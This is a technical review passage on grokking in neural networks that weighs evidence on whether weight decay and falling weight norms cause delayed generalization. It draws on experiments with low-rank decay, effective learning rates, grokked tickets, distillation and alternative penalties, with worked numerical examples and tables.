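If ordinary weight decay only rescales normalized weights, a penalty that also changes their direction might work better. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) tests a penalty on the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Ordinary decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor, whereas low-rank decay subtracts the same amount from each, so the small ones reach zero first.

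For example, if a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, ordinary decay of 10% shrinks them to 9 and 0.9, and their ratio stays at 10. Subtracting 0.9 from each instead gives 9.1 and 0.1, a ratio of 91, so the matrix now acts almost entirely in one direction.

Li trained a two-layer transformer on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, with normalization throughout, including inside the attention heads. Test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps with low-rank decay, but was still below 50% with ordinary decay. The effective number of directions used by the attention matrices fell from about 35 to 3 in the first 500 steps under low-rank decay, but stayed near 25 under ordinary decay.

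Li's comparison puts ordinary decay at a disadvantage because it tests only values of λ up to 0.05, while most experiments on modular addition use λ = 1. In Truong and colleagues' first-passage paper, transformers with λ = 0.097, about twice Li's largest value, took a median of 45,550 steps to grok, so 3,000 steps may be far too few for ordinary decay this weak. Li's draft also has no results from multiple seeds. It shows that a different penalty can produce fast generalization in a normalized network, but not that ordinary decay is useless there. In the freeze experiment, Truong and colleagues' normalized transformer grokked with λ = 1 and failed to grok when they switched decay off.

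Weight decay can help a normalized network indirectly, as Li also acknowledges, because a step of the same length changes the weights' direction more when their norm is smaller.

### Step size relative to the norm

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Lyle, Sokar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a network groks when its updates are large enough, relative to its weights, to change its features. They measure this relative size with the effective learning rate, which is η/w² for plain gradient descent and η/w for optimizers like Adam.

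When the function doesn't depend on the weight norm, doubling the weights halves the gradient, as in the rescaling argument for the Goldilocks zone. A plain gradient step then turns the weight vector through a quarter of the angle, and an Adam step, whose length stays roughly constant, turns it through half the angle.

Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, for a million steps. They let the weight norm change freely in one set of runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in the other. Without layer normalization, the rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently. Networks with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do the same, and the learning rate mattered more than the weight decay coefficient λ. They conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm by itself, is responsible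 for grokking.

They also triggered grokking by raising the learning rate. They first trained a normalized network with a constant norm for up to several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking. The network then generalized when they raised the rate to 0.01 but not when they raised it to 0.001. This is strong evidence that a network can grok without any fall in the norm of its weight matrices, provided its steps are large enough.

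Truong and colleagues reply that in their clamp experiment the norm mattered far more than the learning rate. In their table, a network held at a norm of 71.0 with η = 0.008 has an effective learning rate about five times that of a network held at 46.4 with η = 0.001. If only the effective learning rate mattered, the first network should have grokked sooner, but it took 11 times as long.

That settles the question for this MLP, but the MLP has no layer normalization, so its norm also determines the size of its scores. The formula for the effective learning rate is exact only when the norm does not affect the function. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. A large norm delays grokking mostly by enlarging the scores in a network without normalization, while in a normalized network it mainly affects how far each step turns the weights.

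A large effective learning rate isn't always enough for generalization, however. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization and kept rescaling the weights to a fixed norm, the network failed to generalize even after a million steps. They trace this to the attention block, where normalization makes the inputs much larger, so each head concentrates nearly all its attention on a few symbols and becomes hard to train. The fixed norm prevents the network from shrinking the relevant matrices, as it could if the norm were free.

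Applying weight decay to layer normalization's learned scale factors eliminated the failure. Truong and colleagues' frozen transformer may have failed for the same reason, since it also combined layer normalization with a fixed norm. Repeating the freeze with smaller attention inputs or a higher learning rate would show whether the norm caused those networks to fail.

### Equal norms, different delays

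Another way to test the role of the norm is to compare networks with the same norm that differ in something else. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, did this with sparse subnetworks. They trained a network until it grokked, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. They call the result a "grokked ticket", after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large random networks contain small subnetworks that train unusually well.

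When this subnetwork was trained from its initial weights, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. The main experiments used an MLP on addition modulo 67, but the delay between the two also shortened in a transformer and on other tasks, including sparse parity.

Deleting weights also lowers the norm. If the deleted weights had typical initial sizes, the subnetwork would start at about √0.4, or 63%, of the full network's norm. Minegishi and colleagues therefore trained full networks with the same initial norm as the subnetwork. Neither these networks nor subnetworks of the same size chosen by standard pruning methods generalized faster, so the speedup depended on which weights remained.

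Matching the initial norms rules out the initial norm as the reason for the speed-up. It is weaker evidence against the norm explanation as a whole, because the norms match only at the start, and the clamp experiments show that strong weight decay soon removes the effect of a low initial norm. The choice of which weights to keep also uses information from a network that has already solved the task. Subnetworks taken before the original network had generalized did not fully generalize.

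Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had memorized its training data and searched for weights to delete, leaving the others unchanged. Deletion alone could make the network generalize. Deleting weights necessarily lowers the norm, but scaling down all the weights by the same factor would not make the network generalize, because it leaves every answer of a homogeneous network unchanged.

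### Short changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, changed the weight decay λ for only 500 steps at a time. They saved the complete state of a run at many points between memorization and generalization. From each point they started ten copies, raised or lowered λ by a different amount in each, and then restored it. They recorded how much earlier or later than the original run each copy generalized. The study covers 70 original runs and 239,260 copies.

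The main task is to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. In one example, the network fitted its training data by step 375 and reached 95% test accuracy about 9,000 steps later. Changing λ before about step 5,000 shifted the grokking time unpredictably. After about step 5,500, increasing λ made the network generalize earlier and decreasing it made the network generalize later, with larger changes having larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared.

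In the 30 original runs on this task, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization for the whole plateau. It began a sustained fall only around the time test loss started to improve. Changes in the norm were almost uncorrelated with changes in how orderly the responses were. Two networks with nearly the same norm can therefore be at very different stages on the way to generalization.

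Lin and Wang also compared the weights of each copy with those of the original run at the same test accuracy. A straight line between the two sets of weights often crossed a region of high test loss if λ had been changed early, but usually didn't if it had been changed late. They conclude that early changes can lead a network to a different solution, while late ones mostly affect how soon it reaches a solution.

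They found similar orderly responses on sparse parity and on addition modulo 67, where the norm falls more clearly before generalization. The steady norm on the main task may be unusual, because they chose its runs for their long plateaus and sharp jumps in test accuracy. Only 105 of 1,000 runs qualified, and they analyzed the first 30. On modular addition they used all 16 runs.

Weight decay still acts on the weights while the norm is steady. On the main task λ is 5, so decay alone would halve the norm in about 140 steps. The norm stays level for thousands of steps because the gradient of the loss increases it about as fast as decay shrinks it. A short change in λ upsets that balance. The reported norms come from the original runs, so brief changes in the copies' own norms may still explain why the copies generalized earlier or later.

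## Counterexamples: grokking without a falling norm

Several papers report networks that generalize late while their weight norm rises, including some trained without weight decay. In the clamp experiments, which held the norm fixed, networks grokked at every norm tested, so a high norm doesn't rule out late generalization. The importance of a counterexample depends on which claim it contradicts. It may show that weight decay isn't necessary, that the norm doesn't have to fall, that the norm doesn't predict when a network will generalize, or that the Euclidean norm is a poor measure of how simple a solution is.

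### Modular addition without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, using squared error and plain gradient descent without weight decay. They trained on 90% of the 529 input pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 steps, and the network generalized at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The weight norm increased during training. Other small prime moduli gave similar curves.

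Under the LU mechanism, a network whose norm grows until it generalizes should have started below the critical norm and generalized without delay. This network generalized late, so late generalization requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. The implicit shrinking that Liu and colleagues suggest for runs without weight decay can't explain this delay, because the norm grew.

The delay was mild, however, at one to two thousand steps. The network also hadn't finished fitting its training data when it first got every training answer right. Its squared error was still about 0.06 and kept falling long afterwards, so the gradient could still improve the solution.

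The division run of Power and colleagues and the MNIST run of Prakash and Martin also grokked without explicit decay.

### A regression task that needs a larger norm

Kumar and colleagues analyze a second example mathematically. The inputs are random vectors x with D entries, each of variance 1/D, and the target is ½(b·x)² for a fixed vector b. The network has N hidden units. Unit i has weight vector wᵢ and computes h + (ε/2)h², where h = wᵢ·x. The network averages the units' outputs and multiplies the result by a constant s. Training again uses squared error and plain gradient descent without weight decay.

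The network first fits a mostly linear function, because its initial features represent linear functions most easily. This lowers the training loss but raises the test loss, since the target has no linear part. After 1,000 to 2,000 steps the hidden weights begin to line up with b, and the test loss falls. With 50 training examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalized without delay.

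The weight norm rises during this run, and the formulas suggest it has to. The quadratic part of the output is (sε/2)xᵀMx, where M is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the hidden units. To match the target for every x, sεM must equal bbᵀ. The trace of M is the average squared length of the hidden weight vectors, so in a perfect solution this average is ‖b‖²/(sε), compared with about D at the start.

Kumar and colleagues also describe subtracting the network's initial output, so that the output starts at zero. The change in M must then equal bbᵀ/(sε), and the average squared length grows from D to D + ‖b‖²/(sε). For example, if ‖b‖² = D and sε = 0.5, the perfect solution has 1.73 times the starting norm. Without the subtraction, the norm would rise for sε below 1 and fall for sε above 1.

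This is a valid counterexample to the claim that solutions that generalize have smaller norms. But whether the norm rises or falls can depend on a constant that multiplies the output, so the rise here is weak evidence about other tasks.

### Changing the output scale instead of the norm

The constant s also serves as a control because it changes the output scale without changing the weights. In a two-layer network on the regression task, Kumar and colleagues found that the learning curves depend mainly on α²s, so doubling the initial weights has about the same effect as multiplying the outputs by four. On MNIST with enlarged initial weights, setting s to 0.0001 removed the delay without changing the starting norm. Setting s to 0.15 nearly removed the delay in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Nam and colleagues describe the relevant quantity as a ratio of weights to targets,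 which an experimenter can lower by shrinking the weights or enlarging the targets.

These controls are consistent with the rescaling argument and the temperature experiments. They contradict the claim that a large initial norm is necessary for a delay, but they don't show whether the norm has to fall afterwards.

One of the transformer comparisons is harder to interpret. With s = 0.5, the network grokked at λ = 1 but showed no delay at λ = 5. Raising s to 1.4 at λ = 5 brought the delay back. Kumar and colleagues conclude that lazier training had offset the stronger decay. But they generally divide the learning rate by s². If they did so here, the effective decay rate ηλ in the three runs was 4, 20 and 2.6 times the base learning rate, and slower decay alone could explain why the delay returned.

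### A reward for large weights on MNIST

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) kept weight decay on but made the norm grow. The experiment follows the MNIST setup of Liu and colleagues, with α = 8, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, and runs for 100,000 steps. The paper describes the loss as cross-entropy in the text but as squared error in the list of settings.

Golechha subtracted δw² from the loss, which rewards large weights, and searched by hand for a δ at which the network would grok. With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, test accuracy rose late while the weight norm kept increasing. Golechha concludes that the norm is not the cause of grokking.

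Such a tiny reward would have almost no effect under plain gradient descent, but under AdamW it can matter for weights that get almost no gradient from the training loss. For a weight θᵢ, the reward contributes a gradient of size 4 × 10⁻¹⁰|θᵢ|. Adam's divisor is then close to its small constant, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. The reward therefore increases the weight by a fraction 0.04η per step, while decay removes only 0.01η. Over 100,000 steps, the difference makes the weight about e³ ≈ 20 times as large.

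Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are blank in all 1,000 training images. If they enter the network as zeros, the weights attached to them don't affect the training loss, so the reward can enlarge them freely. The total norm could then rise steeply while the weights that do affect the loss shrink as usual. Golechha reports only the total norm, so the experiment can't rule this out. The experiment is good evidence that the total norm is an unreliable sign of generalization, but much weaker evidence that shrinking weights play no role.

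On the paper's second dataset, the IMDb film reviews, Golechha used the settings of Liu and colleagues. The norm fell as the network generalized, so this result isn't a counterexample.

### Growing norms with help from a teacher

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report growing weight norms in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition and subtraction. They trained a "teacher" network modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained "student" networks modulo 107 on both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation. Students trained with Adam and no weight decay generalized while their norm grew continuously. This happened even when they trained on 20% of the table, which was too little for networks without a teacher to generalize.

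This is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking because the students learned from a teacher. Without a teacher, a network trained on 30% of the table with Adam and no weight decay did not generalize within 15,000 steps, while one trained with AdamW and λ = 1 did. Singh and colleagues also say that distillation removes the sharp transition, so the student results are better evidence of where a network can generalize than of what causes the delay.

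The loss function also favors a growing norm. It replaces the exponential in cross-entropy with StableMax, which turns a score x into x + 1 if x is positive and 1/(1 − x) if it is negative. This avoids numerical errors, but the scores must be much larger to make the network equally confident. With the exponential, the right answer is about 22,000 times as probable as each wrong one when its score is 10 higher. With StableMax, its score must be at least 295 higher. A growing norm is therefore unsurprising whether or not the network generalizes.

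The weight norm has also grown rapidly as networks generalized in ordinary training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* cites experiments by Thilak and colleagues (2022) in which jumps in test accuracy coincided with unstable training and sudden increases in the norm. Thilak and colleagues attributed grokking to this instability, which they found in adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Kumar and colleagues point out that the instability can't be the general cause, because their networks grok with plain gradient descent.

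### The same norm curve with different outcomes

Even when the norm falls, it may not indicate when a network will generalize. *Deep Grokking* describes MNIST networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, trained from enlarged initial weights with λ = 0.01. With 5,000 training images, deeper networks generalized later. With 7,000, the 4-layer network showed no significant delay, while test accuracy in the 8- and 12-layer networks rose in two jumps. Yet at each depth, the norm curves for two training set sizes almost coincided, and they fell smoothly with no visible change at the jumps.

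Weight decay acting nearly alone would produce this. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, decoupled decay by itself shrinks the norm to 37% of its starting value in 100,000 steps, regardless of the data.

Two networks with the same norm curve can still generalize at different times if their critical norms differ. Liu and colleagues expect such differences because they found that the range of good norms widens with more training data. Such cases therefore don't refute the LU mechanism, but the norm alone can't predict when a network will generalize, because the critical norm would have to be measured separately for each dataset.

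The rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions they use, did distinguish the runs. It began to fall when test accuracy started its late rise, and it fell twice in networks whose accuracy rose twice.

*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* also includes a cross-entropy run on 200 MNIST images in which the late improvement came entirely from the falling norm. The paper still concludes that grokking doesn't always require a change in norm.

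### Penalties other than weight decay

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with penalties that favor other kinds of simplicity. They prove that, if the training loss is well behaved near the starting point and the penalty strength β is small, gradient descent first fits the data and then reduces the penalty. The second stage takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ). If the solutions with a small penalty generalize, the model groks, and the delay depends on η and the penalty strength in the same way as under weight decay.

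A two-weight model shows why the Euclidean norm can rise during the second stage. Suppose the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the true rule is x₂, and the only training example is (1, 2) with target 2. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches (0.4, 0.8), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. An ℓ₁ penalty, β(|θ₁| + |θ₂|), then moves the weights along the line of exact fits to (0, 1) in about 1/(ηβ) steps.

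| Stage | Weights | ℓ₁ norm | Euclidean norm | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example fitted | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.4 |
| After the penalty acts | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The correct output for (1, 0) is 0, so the model learns the rule while its Euclidean norm rises. In a linear model that starts from zero, the first exact fit always has the smallest Euclidean norm of any exact fit, so moving to a different one raises the norm.

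Notsawo and colleagues tested a larger version with 30 measurements and 100 coefficients, only 5 of them nonzero. With squared error, η = 0.1 and an ℓ₁ penalty of strength 10⁻⁵, the training error fell to about 10⁻⁶, and the error in the coefficients fell much later. They saw the same pattern when they reconstructed a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 measurements with a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

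Weight decay didn't recover the sparse coefficients. From a large initialization, it produced a sudden late drop in test error as the norm shrank, but the model settled on a wrong solution. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". A falling norm is therefore not sufficient for good generalization either, and the misgrokking experiment of Lyu and colleagues gave a similar result.

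An MLP trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked whether it was regularized with an ℓ₁ penalty, a nuclear-norm penalty or ordinary weight decay. In each case, reducing ηβ, the product of the learning rate and the regularization strength, lengthened the delay. In the ℓ₁ run, the Euclidean norm of the weights increased even though the network generalized.

Notsawo and colleagues report that depth can replace an explicit penalty in linear networks, leading them to sparse or low-rank solutions, and that adding layers can create or remove grokking. This fits the diagonal network described earlier, in which a small Euclidean norm of the weights means a small ℓ₁ norm of the coefficients. Even when two networks compute the same functions, the Euclidean norm may be the right measure of simplicity for only one of them.

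### Different norms for the same function

Chou and colleagues object that the weights can change without changing what the network computes, for example when one ReLU layer is scaled down and the next is scaled up to compensate. They also note that rigorous bounds on generalization often use margins or spectral norms (how much a matrix can stretch its input) rather than the plain weight norm.

This objection is weaker with weight decay. For a ReLU unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, the output depends on the weights only through the product uv, so gradient flow on the loss changes u² and v² by equal amounts, while decay shrinks each at the rate 2λ. The difference u² − v² therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt). If the product stays at 4, weights of (8, 0.5) approach (2, 2), and their norm falls from 8.02 to 2.83 with no change in the function. Once the weights are balanced, the norm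 reflects the size of the function. Without decay, the difference never changes, so part of the norm can be left over from initialization.

Chou and colleagues track the critical dimension instead of the norm. To measure it, they project the last hidden layer's features onto a random subspace and find the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear classifier can still separate the classes at least half the time. Multiplying all the features by a constant doesn't change this number.

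The experiments used MLPs and transformers trained on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity. The critical dimension fell gradually, and about 5% to 50% of its total drop on test data came before test accuracy began to rise. This early drop agrees with the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues found on modular addition. It contradicts the idea that nothing useful happens during the plateau, but it doesn't show what causes the improvement, and shrinking weights could still contribute.

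### The norm needed per unit of margin

The strongest reply to these counterexamples is that a solution can become simpler while the weight norm rises. Under cross-entropy, the norm may keep growing even as the direction of the weights improves. For a homogeneous network, a better measure is the norm the weights would have if they were rescaled to give a training margin of 1. This equals the current norm divided by the L-th root of the current margin, where L is the network's degree of homogeneity, and it falls whenever the normalized margin rises.

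A classifier with weights θ₁ and θ₂ assigns an example to the positive class if θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is positive. An example's true class is positive if x₁ is positive, so both training examples, (1, 3) and (1, −1), are in the positive class. If the weights start at (2, 1), gradient flow on cross-entropy without weight decay later takes them to about (5.28, 0.28).

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, 1) | (5.28, 0.28) |
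| Weight norm | 2.24 | 5.29 |
| Score of (1, 3) | 5 | 6.12 |
| Score of (1, −1) | 1 | 5.00 |
| Training margin | 1 | 5.00 |
| Norm needed for a margin of 1 | 2.24 | 1.06 |
| Score of the test example (1, −3) | −1 | 4.44 |

The norm more than doubles, but the norm needed for a margin of 1 falls by more than half, and the model now classifies the test example correctly. With further training, the weights turn toward (1, 0), where this required norm reaches its minimum of 1. Weight decay would limit the norm's growth and make the improvement visible in the norm itself.

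The next table shows which claim each case contradicts, and so where this reply could help.

| Case | Loss | Optimizer and penalty | Norm | Claim it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, addition modulo 23 | squared error | gradient descent, none | rises | decay and a falling norm are necessary |
| Kumar and colleagues, polynomial regression | squared error | gradient descent, none | rises | decay and a falling norm are necessary |
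| Golechha, MNIST | squared error or cross-entropy | AdamW, λ = 0.01 plus a reward for large weights | rises | the total norm must fall |
| Singh and colleagues, addition and subtraction modulo 107 | StableMax cross-entropy with distillation | Adam, none | rises | solutions that generalize need a falling norm |
| Notsawo and colleagues, sparse coefficients | squared error | gradient descent, ℓ₁ | can rise | the Euclidean norm measures simplicity |
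| *Deep Grokking*, MNIST | squared error | Adam, λ = 0.01 | falls | the norm predicts the onset |

The reply fits the students of Singh and colleagues best, but only tentatively. The theorem that homogeneous networks move toward larger normalized margins covers gradient descent with the usual exponential, not Adam with StableMax, and their transformers may not be exactly homogeneous. Singh and colleagues track the norm but not the normalized margin, which would test the reply directly. The reply could also apply to Golechha's run if the loss was cross-entropy, although the growth of unused weights would hide any improvement in the normalized margin.

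For modular addition with squared error, the reply can explain at most part of the rise. Kumar and colleagues' network got all its training answers right before its outputs reached their targets. If L = 2 and the margin grew from 0.3 to 1 during the delay, the norm could increase by up to 83% without any increase in the norm needed per unit of margin. But the outputs can't keep growing once they match the targets. The reply doesn't apply to polynomial regression, which has no classes and no margins.

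### Can regression grok without weight decay?

Kumar and colleagues mean something different by "fitting the training data" than Boursier and colleagues do, so Kumar's polynomial task may only seem to contradict Boursier's view that regression can't grok without weight decay.

Boursier and colleagues consider a network that reaches zero training loss and improves afterwards. Under gradient descent on squared error, the later improvement requires weight decay or some other force, because the gradient is zero at an exact fit. Kumar and colleagues count a run as grokking if the training loss falls early and the test loss falls much later. They describe the early fit as imperfect, and the remaining error drives the later learning.

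A small training error can sustain a long delay before generalization. Suppose a linear model has to learn θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 from two examples, (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 0.1) with target 0.1. The second example barely affects the training loss, which is (θ₁ − 1)² + 0.01(θ₂ − 1)². The table shows plain gradient descent from zero with learning rate η = 0.1 and no weight decay.

| Step | Weights | Norm | Training loss | Output for (0, 1), target 1 |
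|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 21 | (0.99, 0.04) | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| 2,300 | (1.00, 0.99) | 1.41 | 0.000001 | 0.99 |

After 21 steps, the training loss has fallen by more than 99%, but the output for the test example is still almost zero. The model takes about 100 times as long to get the test example right. The weight norm rises throughout. Making the second example's input smaller would lengthen the delay.

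Boursier and colleagues' claim therefore holds for networks that fit their training data exactly, but it is too strong for networks that only reach a low training loss. The MLP in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* that groks without weight decay may also be learning from a small remaining error. Recording training loss as well as accuracy throughout the plateau would show whether enough error remained to drive the late improvement.
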